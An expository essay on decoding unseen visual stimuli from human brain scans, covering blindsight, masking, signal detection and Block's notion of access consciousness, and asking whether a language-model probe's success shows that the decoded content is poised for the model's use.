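# Decoding unseen stimuli from the human brain and what it implies for language model probes

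## Access consciousness, brain decoding and language model probes

Brain decoding means predicting what a person is seeing, remembering or thinking about from a recording of their brain activity. A classifier, a computer program that sorts recordings into categories, makes the prediction after training on recordings whose category the experimenter already knows. In most studies, the person could have given the answer just as well by speaking. In 2005, the neuroscientists John-Dylan Haynes and Geraint Rees reported an exception. Their classifier used activity in primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, to tell better than chance which way a grating (a patch of parallel stripes) tilted, while the volunteers could only guess. The volunteers' brains contained information about the tilt that an outsider could access but the volunteers apparently could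 not.

Researchers who study language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, use a similar tool. They train a classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of a text from the network's activity as it processes that text. Probes often succeed, but their success may not show that the property is available to the model in the way that a grating's tilt is available to a person who sees it and can talk about it and act on it. The brain-scanning results are a reason for caution, because classifiers decoded stimuli that the volunteers did not see. How strong a reason depends on what "available" means and on what a classifier's success establishes.

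### Phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), which argued that the word "consciousness" covers several concepts and that people reason badly when they confuse them. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, meaning what it is like, for example, to have a toothache or to hear a sound as coming from the left rather than the right. Block says he cannot define it without going in a circle and can only point to it with synonyms and examples.

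Access consciousness he does define, by what it does. Every perception or thought has a content, the thing it represents, for instance that there is a horizontal line over there. A state is access-conscious if, because someone is in that state, a representation of its content is

1. poised for use as a premise in reasoning,
2. poised for the rational control of action, and
3. poised for the rational control of speech.

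The three conditions together are sufficient for access consciousness, but Block does not treat all of them as necessary. He gives the condition on speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees, which cannot talk, can have access-conscious states. He still thinks the ability to report something is often the best practical guide to access.

The word "rational" excludes patients with blindsight. Damage to primary visual cortex can leave a person with a blind area in the visual field. When a line is flashed there, these patients say they saw nothing, yet some can reliably guess whether it was vertical or horizontal. Block holds that such a patient has no access consciousness of the line. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it until he has heard himself guess and believed what he heard. That belief is a different state from the one in his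 visual system.

Block illustrates what is missing with an imaginary patient, the "superblindsighter", who learns to prompt himself, so nobody has to ask him to choose between two options. The knowledge that there is a horizontal line in his blind area just comes to him, the way some people just know what time it is. He can then report it and reason from it, although he insists that he sees nothing there. Block counts the content as access-conscious in this patient, but reports finding no real superblindsighter.

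He acknowledges that excluding ordinary blindsight is a choice. He writes that access comes in degrees and kinds, and that the guesses would count under a looser notion. In a note, he grades the real patient's access as poor, the superblindsighter's as medium and that of normal sight as high-quality. Under the looser notion, more cases would count as access consciousness, in both brains and machines.

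Access consciousness is defined by function, so one can ask whether a machine has it without first deciding whether the machine experiences anything. Block thinks it conceivable that a robot might perform the same computations as a person and have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness, though he calls such cases very controversial. The claims below about access in language models leave open whether the models experience anything.

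### What "poised" means

Block explains "poised" in a note as "ready and waiting". The word refers to a disposition, a fact about what would happen if the occasion arose. A content can be poised to guide speech while the person is silent, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

Not every disposition is enough for access consciousness. In *In Praise of Poise*, Stoljar gives the example of a Tintin book lying on the floor of his study. Just seeing it disposes him to do various things, such as reach for it if he wants it. Nearly every perception, belief or intention brings similar dispositions, so defining access consciousness by dispositions alone would make nearly every mental state access-conscious. Being poised is a stronger condition than being disposed, because it means being on the verge of doing what one is disposed to do.

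Some critics thought the definition was still too weak. The philosopher Tyler Burge described someone who pictures a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind works, unnoticed, on a philosophical problem. He could call up the philosophical thoughts at any moment, so they seem to be poised, yet they are not conscious. Partly in response to such objections, Block changed his definition. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, the revised version of his paper, he requires that a representation be "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for direct rational control of action. This makes access consciousness something that is happening rather than something that could happen. Stoljar doubts that the change helps, because "for free use" looks like a disposition again. He would keep poise and add that the person's attention to the content must produce it.

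Their dispute matters less here than the point both definitions share, which is that access-conscious content is, as Block puts it, relative to a system. It depends on what the representation does in that system. Activity inside a single specialised part of the brain can't make a content access-conscious by itself, because access depends on how that part supplies the systems that reason and decide. Even a detailed recording of one region leaves this relation out. The original word, "poised", is useful for comparing brains with language models because it makes clear that a claim about access is a claim about what the system would do across many occasions.

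Block also does not want an unconscious state to count as access-conscious merely because it causes a second, access-conscious state with the same content.

### How a decoder works

Most of the brain studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI), which measures local changes in the proportion of oxygenated blood rather than the firing of nerve cells. These changes follow neural activity in a way that can be complex. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks typically a few millimetres across, and records one number for each every couple of seconds.

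An experimenter might show someone two gratings, one tilted left and one tilted right, many times each. For every presentation, the experimenter records the responses of N chosen voxels and the label "left" or "right". Each presentation is then a point in N-dimensional space. With two voxels, the points can be plotted on paper, where they form two overlapping clouds. Training the classifier means finding the straight line that best separates the clouds. With three voxels the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. The classifier learns a weight for each voxel, multiplies each voxel's response by its weight and adds up the results. It outputs "left" if the total exceeds a threshold and "right" otherwise.

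A classifier with enough voxels can separate almost any set of points, even if their labels are meaningless, so its success on its training data proves nothing. *Decoding Patterns of Human Brain Activity* (Tong and Pratte, 2012) describes the usual remedy, cross-validation. The experimenter sets aside part of the data, often one whole scanner run, trains the classifier on the rest, and tests it on the part set aside. The experimenter then repeats this with a different part each time, until the classifier has labelled every stimulus presentation once.

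The experimenter compares the resulting accuracy with the chance level, which for two equally frequent gratings is 50%. Over 100 test presentations, a classifier with no information about the gratings will often score between 45% and 55% by luck. A score of 52% is significantly above chance at the conventional 5% level (in a one-sided test) only with roughly 1,700 or more presentations. Many decoding results are only modestly above chance, which is enough to show that information is present but not that there is much of it.

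### Why many weak voxels make a strong decoder

Tong and Yukiyasu Kamitani had shown in 2005 that the orientation of a grating could be decoded from voxels three millimetres wide. It was not obvious that this would work, because nerve cells that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns less than a millimetre wide. A voxel that size includes columns of every preference, so its response should be about the same whichever way the grating tilts. Tong and Kamitani's simulations suggested an explanation, which Tong and Pratte restate: the columns are irregular, so each voxel happens to contain slightly more of one preference than of another, and a classifier can combine many slight biases into a reliable prediction.

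A small calculation shows how much pooling can improve accuracy. Suppose that a voxel's response to a given grating varies between presentations along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that its average response is 0.1 higher for one tilt than for the other. If a classifier's threshold is halfway between the two averages, each average is 0.05 from the threshold, so the classifier is wrong whenever noise shifts the response by more than 0.05 toward the threshold. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(0.05), or 52%, where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

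Now let the classifier add up n such voxels. The distance between the two averages grows in proportion to n and becomes 0.1 × n. The noise grows more slowly, because independent fluctuations partly cancel, and its standard deviation is only √n. Measured in standard deviations, the distance is therefore √n × 0.1. (Psychologists call this measure sensitivity, or d′; at zero the two stimuli are indistinguishable.) The accuracy is

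Φ(√n × 0.1 / 2).

For 100 voxels this gives Φ(0.5), which is 69%, and for 400 voxels 84%.

The formula assumes that the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread for both gratings, that the gratings are equally frequent, that every voxel separates them equally well, and that the classifier is given each voxel's preferred tilt. A real classifier has to learn these preferences from limited data and will do somewhat worse. The most important assumption is that the noise is independent across voxels. If the noise in every pair of voxels has a correlation of 0.1 and all the voxels prefer the same tilt, a hundred voxels give only 56% accuracy, and adding more will never raise it to 57%. If the noise is equally correlated but half the voxels prefer left and half prefer right, the classifier can cancel the shared noise by subtracting one group's responses from the other's, and accuracy returns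 to 70%.

The pooled figure of 69% measures what an observer can extract by seeing all hundred voxels at once and knowing the right weights. It would be the same whether or not another part of the brain takes a similar weighted sum.

### From brain decoders to probes

*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces probing to neuroscience, where researchers began training models on a system's internal activity to see what they could predict from it. Several research groups applied the idea to artificial networks around 2016. Under the paper's definition, which fits both fields, a researcher probes a system by presenting it with a set of stimuli, recording its activations, and finding the mapping that best predicts from those activations some feature the researcher has defined independently of the system.

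Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers that can be thousands long. Each layer of the network in turn takes these vectors as input and adds its results to them. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. It corresponds to the pattern of voxels, and each coordinate of the vector corresponds to one voxel.

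The rest of the procedure is almost the same as in brain decoding. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes it for parts of speech. The researcher collects sentences in which every word has a label such as "noun" or "verb", feeds them to the model, and saves the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher then trains the probe on these pairs of activations and labels, and tests it on words that were not used in training. The probe is typically a linear classifier, like the one that separates left from right tilts. The chance level is a little harder to set than with gratings, because labels in real text are rarely balanced. If 60% of the words are nouns, a probe that always outputs "noun" is right 60% of the time.

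The scanner records a blurred, delayed signal of blood oxygen, whereas a researcher can save every number in a language model's layer exactly. A failure to decode something from a brain may therefore occur only because the scanner is imprecise. Researchers can also overwrite a model's activations and watch what changes, which neuroscientists can do only crudely in a brain.

Both fields also face a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". If each stage of a system computes its output only from the stage before, later stages cannot contain information about the stimulus that earlier stages lacked. A powerful enough classifier could therefore recognise faces from the activity of the retina, but the recognition would happen in the classifier rather than the retina. Partly for this reason, Tong and Pratte favour linear classifiers, which can add up what is already there but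 do little further computing. Ivanova and colleagues give another reason, which is that a linear classifier roughly approximates what the next stage of the system could itself pick up. They add that the match is inexact because many nerve cells and most layers of a language model combine their inputs in nonlinear ways.

### Decodable, used and poised

Three different things can be true of information inside a system, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

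Information is *decodable* when an outside classifier can recover it from a system's internal activity better than chance. A recording of that activity and a set of labels are enough to show this.

Information is *used* when changing it inside the system changes what the system does next. Showing this requires intervening on the information, or at least varying it while keeping everything else fixed. Decodable information may go unused, and Millière considers this the main worry about probing, because a probe establishes only a correlation.

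A representation is *poised*, in Block's sense, when reasoning, action and report could all use it directly, whether or not they are doing so now. Showing this requires testing the system on a range of tasks, including some it was not specially prepared for.

Blindsight shows that information can be used without being poised, since the tilt of the line affects the patient's guess and nothing else. Block describes a similar effect in people with no brain damage. They count the vowels in a list of words, under conditions that leave them unable to recall or recognise the words later, or even to guess them above chance. But when asked to complete "rea-" in any way they like, they are more likely to write "reason" if it was on the list. They retain the word in some form that influences what they write, but they could not have told anyone that they had read it. Information can also be poised without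 being used at the moment, as when someone is ready to tell a visitor about the open window but no visitor has asked.

### The inference from a probe to access

The argument is an inference from a probe's success to a conclusion about access consciousness. Let C be any content, for example that the subject of a sentence is plural.

1. A probe trained on a language model's activations predicts C better than chance on texts that it has not met.
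2. If so, information about C is present in the model's activations.
3. If information about C is present in a system's internal activity, C is poised for use in the system's reasoning and in its rational control of action and report.
4. A system in which C is poised in this way is access-conscious of C.
5. Therefore the model is access-conscious of C.

Premise 1 is an ordinary experimental result. Premise 2 is plausible if the researcher has ruled out that the probe itself supplies the answer, and premise 4 is Block's definition. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3. People who work with probes often make a much weaker claim. Ivanova and colleagues, for example, write that when a classifier performs well, the features "can potentially be used in downstream computations". The gap between "can potentially be used" and "poised" is at least as wide as the one Stoljar finds between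 being disposed to do something and being on the verge of doing it.

The retina is a problem for premise 3. Tong and Pratte point out that its activity patterns would stay robust in a person under anaesthesia or in a deep coma, so a classifier could decode a scene from the retina of someone who has access to nothing at that moment. A defender of the argument could limit the premise to awake subjects, and to information that a simple classifier can find in a part of the system that specialises in it.

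The brain studies of unseen stimuli are harder to exclude in this way. The volunteers are awake and trying to answer. The signal comes from visual cortex, whose cells respond selectively to orientation, and the decoders are simple. If we replace the model with a volunteer and the probe with a brain decoder, the counterparts of premises 1 and 2 are true. Premise 3 then implies that the volunteer can report the tilt and reason from it, but the volunteer can only guess.

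This refutes premise 3 only if the volunteers lacked access to the tilt. A volunteer who faintly saw the stripes but was too cautious to say so would not be a counterexample. Even a clear counterexample would refute only the claim that everything a probe can read is poised. A defender could still hold that such information is usually poised, or that it is poised in language models even if not in brains. A successful probe would then be evidence of access, but not proof.

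## What makes a stimulus unseen

To test premise 3 with a brain scanner, an experimenter has to stop a volunteer from seeing a stimulus that reaches the eye, and then show that the volunteer did not see it. Hiding the stimulus is fairly easy, and most of the dispute is about whether the volunteer saw it anyway.

### Hiding a stimulus from a healthy observer

In masking, the experimenter flashes a picture and shows another pattern, the mask, in the same place just before it, just after it, or both. Haynes and Rees followed their striped gratings with a mask that had no tilt, so it could cover the stripes without revealing their tilt (Rees, 2007, *Neural correlates of the contents of visual awareness in humans*). Masking works only for brief pictures, with a limit of 100 milliseconds according to Fogelson, Kohler and colleagues (2014) in *Unconscious neural processing differs with method used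 to render stimuli invisible*. In *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) showed faces and houses for 16.7 milliseconds between two masks.

Continuous flash suppression can hide a picture for much longer, sometimes for several minutes. When each eye receives a different picture, people see one for a few seconds and then the other, switching unpredictably. But if one eye receives a high-contrast pattern that keeps changing, people see that pattern almost all the time. Fogelson and colleagues showed each volunteer's dominant eye a patchwork of coloured rectangles that changed ten times a second, and showed the other eye the outline of a face or a tool. The hidden picture occasionally becomes visible, so the volunteers had a button to report seeing anything besides the rectangles.

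Fogelson and colleagues hid the same pictures differently, using chromatic flicker fusion, which gives both eyes the same input. Red and green versions of the outline alternate at 30 hertz, too fast for people to tell the colours apart, so they see an even, dark green field. This works only if the red and green look equally bright. Each volunteer therefore adjusted the green beforehand until the flicker was as faint as possible.

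In blindsight, a stimulus can be bright and in plain view but go unseen because the patient's primary visual cortex is permanently damaged. Researchers can compare the blind area with the intact part of the same person's visual field, which they cannot do with a masked picture. But Haynes and Rees decoded their gratings from primary visual cortex, the area that is damaged in these patients. Blindsight is therefore evidence about what people can do with information they say they do not see, rather than about what a classifier can read in an intact visual cortex.

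### Denial and chance-level guessing

A stimulus is subjectively invisible if the volunteer reports not seeing it. It is objectively invisible if the volunteer does no better than chance on a forced-choice test, which requires an answer of "face" or "house" every time, even if it is a guess. Rees accepts either result as a sign that a stimulus is unconscious.

The tests can give different results. Stein and colleagues told volunteers to press "invisible" only when they had absolutely no idea of the category. On trials they called invisible, the volunteers still distinguished faces from houses with a d′ of 1.20.

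Signal detection theory explains how such a gap could arise without unconscious perception. Suppose an observer has to say whether a faint line appeared. Every trial produces some internal response, which varies even when the screen is blank. Suppose also that responses to a blank screen follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the line raises the average to 1.2, so d′ is 1.2. The observer sets a criterion and says "yes" whenever the response exceeds it.

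An unbiased observer puts the criterion halfway between the two averages, at 0.6. If lines and blank screens are equally frequent, the proportion of correct answers is Φ(0.6), or 73%. A cautious observer might put the criterion at 2 instead. This observer almost never reports a line that is not there, but denies every line whose response falls below 2, which is

Φ(2 − 1.2) = Φ(0.8) = 79%

of the lines shown. The two observers receive exactly the same signal and differ only in how much of it they require before they say "yes".

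A forced choice can remove this difference. The line appears in one of two intervals, and the observer says which. The observer can pick the interval with the stronger response, however weak both are. Accuracy is then Φ(1.2/√2), or 80%, even for the observer who denies seeing 79% of lines when asked about them one at a time. Similarly, a response too weak to produce a "yes" may still carry enough information to favour "horizontal" over "vertical", so a person can deny seeing a line and then name its orientation better than chance.

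Psychologists call this the problem of the criterion. In their published debate, Phillips and Block recall that critics used it against much of the early work on unconscious perception.

Whether people deny seeing a stimulus also depends on what they take "seeing" to mean. The philosopher Ian Phillips gives examples from masking in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. Some people detect a masked target because the mask looks dimmer or seems to expand. They may do as well as if they had seen the target distinctly, but still say "no" when the experimenter asks whether they saw it.

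Phillips reads a well-known experiment by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham this way. Their volunteers identified a masked shape equally well whether the mask came 33 or 104 milliseconds later, but reported seeing the shape less often at the shorter delay. Lau and Passingham concluded that awareness can differ while performance stays the same. Phillips points out that at 33 milliseconds the shape and the mask fuse into a single object. People can work out the shape from the blend, but are understandably reluctant to say they saw the shape itself.

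Chance-level forced choice avoids the problem of the criterion, but it treats every success as a sign of awareness, so it would miss anyone who discriminated a stimulus without being aware of it. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many such procedures are too strict, and that unconscious perception, if it exists, may be more common than they suggest. Strict tests also lead experimenters to use very brief or faint stimuli, which produce less brain activity for a classifier to detect.

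A forced choice also tests only the feature being judged. A volunteer who performs at chance on a grating's tilt may still see that there are stripes. The argument about access still holds as long as the classifier decodes the tilt rather than just the presence of stripes.

Megan Peters and Lau devised a test that avoids the criterion without treating every success as awareness. Volunteers judged the tilt of a masked grating in two intervals, only one of which contained a grating, and then chose which judgement to bet on. Someone who could discriminate gratings without any awareness of them should judge well but bet at random. *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (Phillips, 2021) reports that Peters and Lau found no above-chance judgement without above-chance betting, and that a later experiment with continuous flash suppression had the same result. If this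 is typical of healthy observers, those who can discriminate a stimulus that they deny seeing usually have some access to it. Studies that rely on denial alone are then weak evidence against premise 3, and studies in which the volunteers also guess at chance are much better evidence.

### The difficulty of proving chance performance

A test with too few trials can fail to detect that people are guessing better than chance, yet experimenters often take a non-significant result to mean that a group was guessing blindly. An observer whose true accuracy is 60% needs 32 correct answers out of 50 to beat chance significantly (in a one-sided test at the 5% level), and will fall short about two times in three. Stein and colleagues found that imaging studies had often tested only four to eight people. Many had also measured awareness in a separate session, with considerably fewer trials than they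 used for the brain recordings.

Whether a stimulus counts as unseen also depends on the rule for excluding data. Fogelson and colleagues discarded a scanner run if the volunteer guessed the category of the hidden pictures with more than 75% accuracy. Each run contained only 16 pictures hidden by each method, so this rule would usually have kept runs from a volunteer whose true accuracy was 65%.

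A better approach is to compare how probable the data are if people perform at chance with how probable they are if people perform above chance. Stein and colleagues did this for 43 people, whose d′ for the most heavily masked pictures averaged 0.02. The result was about four times as probable if the group was at chance, which by the usual conventions is moderate evidence for chance performance.

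Some experimenters test everyone and keep only the people who score at chance. Suppose 100 volunteers, all with a true accuracy of 60%, take a 50-trial test. About ten of them will get 25 or fewer right through bad luck. If the experimenter selects those ten as "unaware" and tests them again, their average will return to about 60%, an effect known as regression to the mean. They may therefore see just as much in the scanner as the 90 people the experimenter excluded.

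Differences in how well people discriminate a hidden stimulus are not all luck. In *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, each participant completed about 500 trials at each timing of the hidden stimulus. Some discriminated it above chance at most timings, while others stayed near chance, and the answers were too consistent for measurement noise alone to explain the spread. The standard error of a person's accuracy is about 2 percentage points with 500 trials, compared with 7 with 50, so selecting people on the longer test is much safer, particularly if a second test confirms the result.

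Another problem is that a classifier can score significantly above chance when the person doesn't, even if the two are almost equally accurate. *Number processing outside awareness?* describes the standard reasoning in experiments on hidden stimuli. People perform close to chance when they judge the stimulus directly, but it significantly affects their reaction times or brain activity, so researchers infer that the brain is more sensitive to the stimulus than the person's judgements are. But if volunteers are right 52% of the time and a classifier 54%, a large enough experiment might find only the classifier significantly above chance, even though the difference between them could easily be luck.

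*Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* proposes fixing this by converting both performances to d′ and testing the difference directly. If the brain measure is reliably more sensitive, the experiment has found what the psychologist Sascha Meyen and colleagues call an indirect task advantage, which many published studies do not seem to have.

Even a comparison of d′ values is unfair if the classifier has better data. Fogelson and colleagues averaged the brain responses within each scanner run before classifying them, whereas their volunteers judged one presentation at a time. Averaging four presentations with independent noise doubles d′, so a d′ of 0.2 would become 0.4 and an accuracy of 54% would become 58%, although no single response had become more informative. The scanner's imprecision puts the classifier at a disadvantage, because the scanner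 may miss information that the brain contains. So even if the classifier does no better than the volunteer, the volunteer may not have access to all of that information.

### What blindsight patients can do

In 1973, Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost reported that patients with damage at the back of the brain could locate lights in areas where they said they saw nothing. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues then studied a patient known as DB and named the phenomenon blindsight. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* recounts that DB was only roughly right when he moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, but much more accurate when he reached for it with a finger. He could also tell an X from an O well above chance, and did better with larger figures.

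The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a road accident at age eight. He says he has no vision to his right, yet in some experiments he has judged the direction of movement there almost without error.

Phillips argues that these patients see consciously but very poorly, and that they don't acknowledge it because their criterion is cautious. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey had found that GY's criterion lay about 2 standard deviations above the unbiased point when he had to say "yes" or "no" to each stimulus, but that he was essentially unbiased in a two-interval forced choice. The cautious observer in the example above was only 1.4 standard deviations from the unbiased point. With GY's criterion and the same d′ of 1.2, that observer would say "no" to 92% of the lines.

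If caution explains the denials, a different question should produce different answers. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked GY to press a button when he saw something, and he hardly ever pressed it for stimuli in his blind area. When they asked him to press it for anything he was aware of, he responded across large parts of that area. A finer scale for reporting awareness can have a similar effect. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) replicated the typical findings of blindsight in a patient, GR. But when she could also report weak or almost clear experiences, her success seemed to depend on vague conscious vision.

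The patients' remaining vision is also strange enough to explain why they hesitate to call it seeing. GY could tell red from blue 92% of the time, but only 48% of the time when he kept his eyes closed until the patch had appeared. He seems to have been responding to how strongly the patch's sudden onset stood out rather than to its colour. He has compared moving stimuli to a black shadow on a black background.

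Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli but doubt that this awareness explains what the patients can do, because knowing that something appeared does not tell anyone what it was. Phillips stresses that SL, a patient tested in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016), performed no better than chance whenever she reported no experience at all. Michel and Lau reply that she was at chance on four of the five tasks and still reported awareness on more than half of the trials. GY's results with colours suggest that a vague experience can sometimes be enough, since one patch may simply stand out more than another. It is harder to see how a vague experience would reveal the direction in which something moved.

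Michel and Lau's best evidence comes from an experiment in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli in GY's intact field until he discriminated them no better than those in his blind field. He reported awareness of 43% of the stimuli in the intact field and 3% in the blind field. Tiredness or general caution cannot explain a difference within one person and one experiment. Phillips answers that equal scores do not imply equal vision. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from which lamp is lit, while another driver can tell from its colour. If the two halves of GY's visual field look different to him, he may well apply different criteria for reporting awareness in each.

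GY also bet money on his answers. He placed high bets as often for the blind field as for the intact one, so he evidently knew he was doing well overall. But in the blind field his high bets were less closely related to whether he was right.

Michel and Lau's theoretical reply is that there may be two criteria. A *response criterion* governs what a person is willing to say, and a *perceptual criterion* determines whether activity in the visual system produces an experience at all. Cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people don't constantly have faint experiences of elephants. If brain damage leaves the signals below the perceptual criterion, patients may deny seeing anything because they experience nothing. Phillips considers a single criterion simpler. Michel and Lau point to experiments in which researchers unpredictably altered the activity of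 cells in the primary visual cortex of mice from one presentation to the next. The animals' criterion shifted while their sensitivity hardly changed, and the shifts were probably too quick to be a change of strategy.

Answers alone cannot separate the two criteria, so the dispute over experience remains open. Access is easier to assess because it shows in what a patient can do with the information. In another experiment, Persaud and Cowey showed GY a grating in one of two places and asked him to name the place where it had *not* appeared. With high-contrast gratings in his blind field, he chose the grating's actual position 62% of the time under this instruction and 64% of the time when asked to pick it.

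Phillips thinks that GY followed his usual hunch unless he was confident that he had seen the grating, which was rare because his criterion was strict. That would explain the errors without appealing to unconscious perception. Even so, GY could have done well by choosing whichever place gave the weaker impression. Information about the grating influenced his choice, but not in the way the instruction required, so his access to that information was poor whether or not he had a faint experience of the grating.

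### What superblindsight isolates

Block's superblindsighter simply knows things about his blind area, without being asked to guess. If he and an ordinary blindsight patient are equally sensitive to the orientation of a line, with the same d′, they will score the same in a forced choice. But if nobody asks, the ordinary patient has no opinion about the line, whereas the superblindsighter believes that it is horizontal and can plan accordingly.

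*Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* observes that real patients tend not to form beliefs about their blind area until they learn, to their surprise, that their guesses are reliable. Even then they are not superblindsighters, because they still have to guess before they can believe anything about the line. Since the superblindsighter has no visual experience of the line either, the example separates being poised from both accuracy and experience. Poised content is available without a prompt, and reasoning and action can use it directly.

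Phillips warns against treating spontaneous action as the mark of consciousness, because people ignore much of what they consciously perceive, such as the hum of a computer fan. The hum is still poised for use, since someone who hears it could mention it or switch off the computer without first guessing whether there is a hum. The relevant test is therefore whether people could use the information in unfamiliar tasks and without a list of options, even if they never do.

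### What a denial can establish

A sincere denial of seeing a stimulus is primarily evidence about access, because access-conscious content is available to control report. On its own, the denial may only reflect caution or a narrow idea of what counts as seeing. If the same person also guesses at chance about the same feature, over enough trials to make a hidden ability unlikely, the evidence that access is missing is much stronger. A person who cannot even guess a grating's tilt cannot use that tilt in reasoning.

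Whether the person also lacks any experience of the tilt is a further question. Rees uses "awareness" to mean the ability to report a stimulus, so for him there is no further question. Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, asks how we could find out whether people experience representations that never reach the mechanisms they use to report. He believes people can experience more than they can access, a view known as overflow.

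Much of the argument about overflow concerns an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. He briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They felt they had seen all twelve but could name only about four. If a tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, they could usually name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. Block concludes that they experienced more letters than they could access at once. Opponents, including the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, reply that people may have only a sketchy impression of most of the letters until the tone directs their attention to a row.

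Sperling's result gives limited support to the idea that people experience masked stimuli. His volunteers could have named the letters in any row if the right tone had sounded, whereas no cue helps a volunteer who cannot guess the tilt of a grating. Such a volunteer might still experience the tilt without having any access to it, but that would not support premise 3, which is about what the volunteer can use.

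## What has been decoded from unseen stimuli

The clearest counterexample to premise 3 would be a feature that a classifier can decode from people's brains even though they guess no better than chance about it. Researchers have looked for such features in striped gratings, in pictures of faces, animals and tools, in written language, and in scenes where one object is out of place. The evidence is strongest for simple visual content and gets weaker as the content depends more on meaning.

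### Orientation

In *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, Haynes and Rees first tested visible gratings. Four volunteers looked at stripes tilted 45 degrees to the left or right while a scanner recorded activity in primary visual cortex (V1). Most voxels responded slightly more to one tilt than to the other, and many showed the same preference in both halves of the data. A classifier using only the best voxel was right about 60% of the time. With 20 to 50 voxels, it reached about 80% from a single brain image. The average activity of V1 did not differ between the tilts, so the information was only in the pattern across voxels.

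They then hid the gratings from four volunteers, two of whom had taken part in the first experiment. For 15 seconds at a time, a grating with one tilt appeared for 17 milliseconds out of every 200, and a mask appeared for 167 of the rest. Each volunteer therefore received about 75 presentations of the same tilt before choosing between left and right, but the volunteers were right only 50.3% of the time. A classifier using 100 voxels was right about 57% of the time and beat chance for each of the four.

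This comparison favours the volunteers in one way. They could draw on the whole 15 seconds, whereas the classifier judged one brain image at a time. An accuracy of 57% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.35. If the ten images from each trial had independent noise, adding them up would multiply d′ by √10 and raise the accuracy to

Φ(√10 × 0.35 / 2) = Φ(0.55) = 71%.

The real gain would be smaller, because blood oxygen changes slowly and successive images share much of their noise. For the same reason, the 900 images from each person provide less evidence than 900 independent tests would.

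Training gave the classifier a different advantage. In each round, it learned from about 720 images labelled with the correct tilt. The volunteers had practised the task, but they had no labelled examples of what each tilt did to their own V1. The result therefore shows that the two tilts produced different patterns in V1, but not whether any other part of the brain could interpret the difference.

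Just four volunteers took part, with 90 guesses each. For 360 guesses in total, the margin of sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way, so the volunteers' true average accuracy could have been as high as 55%. Haynes and Rees cite earlier experiments that make the finding more believable. In those experiments, gratings too fine for people to see still produced aftereffects that depended on the gratings' orientation, so cells that respond to orientation must have registered them too.

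The decoder did much worse in V2 and V3, the areas next to V1. Its accuracy also fell there for visible gratings, so Haynes and Rees expressed its accuracy for hidden gratings in each area as a percentage of its accuracy for visible ones, after correcting for guessing. The result was 27.6% in V1, but only 4.3% in V2 and 5.0% in V3, where decoding of the hidden gratings was not reliably above chance. Haynes and Rees don't conclude that the information stopped at V1, because the three areas differ in size and structure and the hidden gratings may have activated V2 and V3 weakly.

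### Faces, houses and tools

The brain has to combine many simple features to recognise a face, so decoding the category of an unseen picture would suggest that the picture had received more processing than a grating needs. In 2008, Sterzer, Haynes and Rees reported that they could decode category from the ventral temporal cortex when continuous flash suppression hid the pictures. Parts of this region, which is on the underside of the brain, respond especially strongly to faces or to places.

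Fogelson and colleagues used the same method of hiding and did not find category information there. They showed 17 people outline drawings of four faces and four tools for two seconds at a time. The volunteers guessed correctly 49.7% of the time under flash suppression and 49.4% under flicker fusion, compared with 99.4% when the drawings were visible. The classifier was always tested on faces and tools that were not in its training data, so recognising a particular drawing would not have been enough.

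The classifier could tell visible faces from visible tools in 12 of the 67 brain regions examined, and only those 12 were searched for information about the hidden drawings. Under flash suppression, three regions held such information, all in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain. Under flicker fusion, one of the same regions, the lingual gyrus, held it, as did the fusiform gyrus of the temporal lobe and part of the precentral sulcus in the frontal lobe. The classifier's d′ in these regions ranged from about 0.25 to 0.43, which corresponds to an accuracy of 55% to 59%.

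The same drawings, equally invisible, could therefore be decoded from different brain regions depending on how the experimenters had hidden them. A map of significant regions exaggerates this contrast, because a region can pass the threshold with one method and narrowly miss it with the other even if the results hardly differ. When Fogelson and colleagues compared the methods directly, only two regions differed reliably. Decoding worked better with flash suppression in the middle occipital gyrus and with flicker fusion in the precentral sulcus.

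They suggest that they may have failed to match the 2008 result because they used line drawings, which contain less detail than the pictures in earlier studies. The tools in their drawings were also long and thin, while the faces were rounder, so a classifier could have succeeded by detecting elongation even if the brain never represented the drawing as a tool.

The strongest evidence comes from Stein and colleagues, whose 43 volunteers performed at chance when judging the most heavily masked pictures of faces and houses. Each person judged 200 of these pictures during the scan, and the researchers did not exclude anyone for performing too well, so regression to the mean is not a concern.

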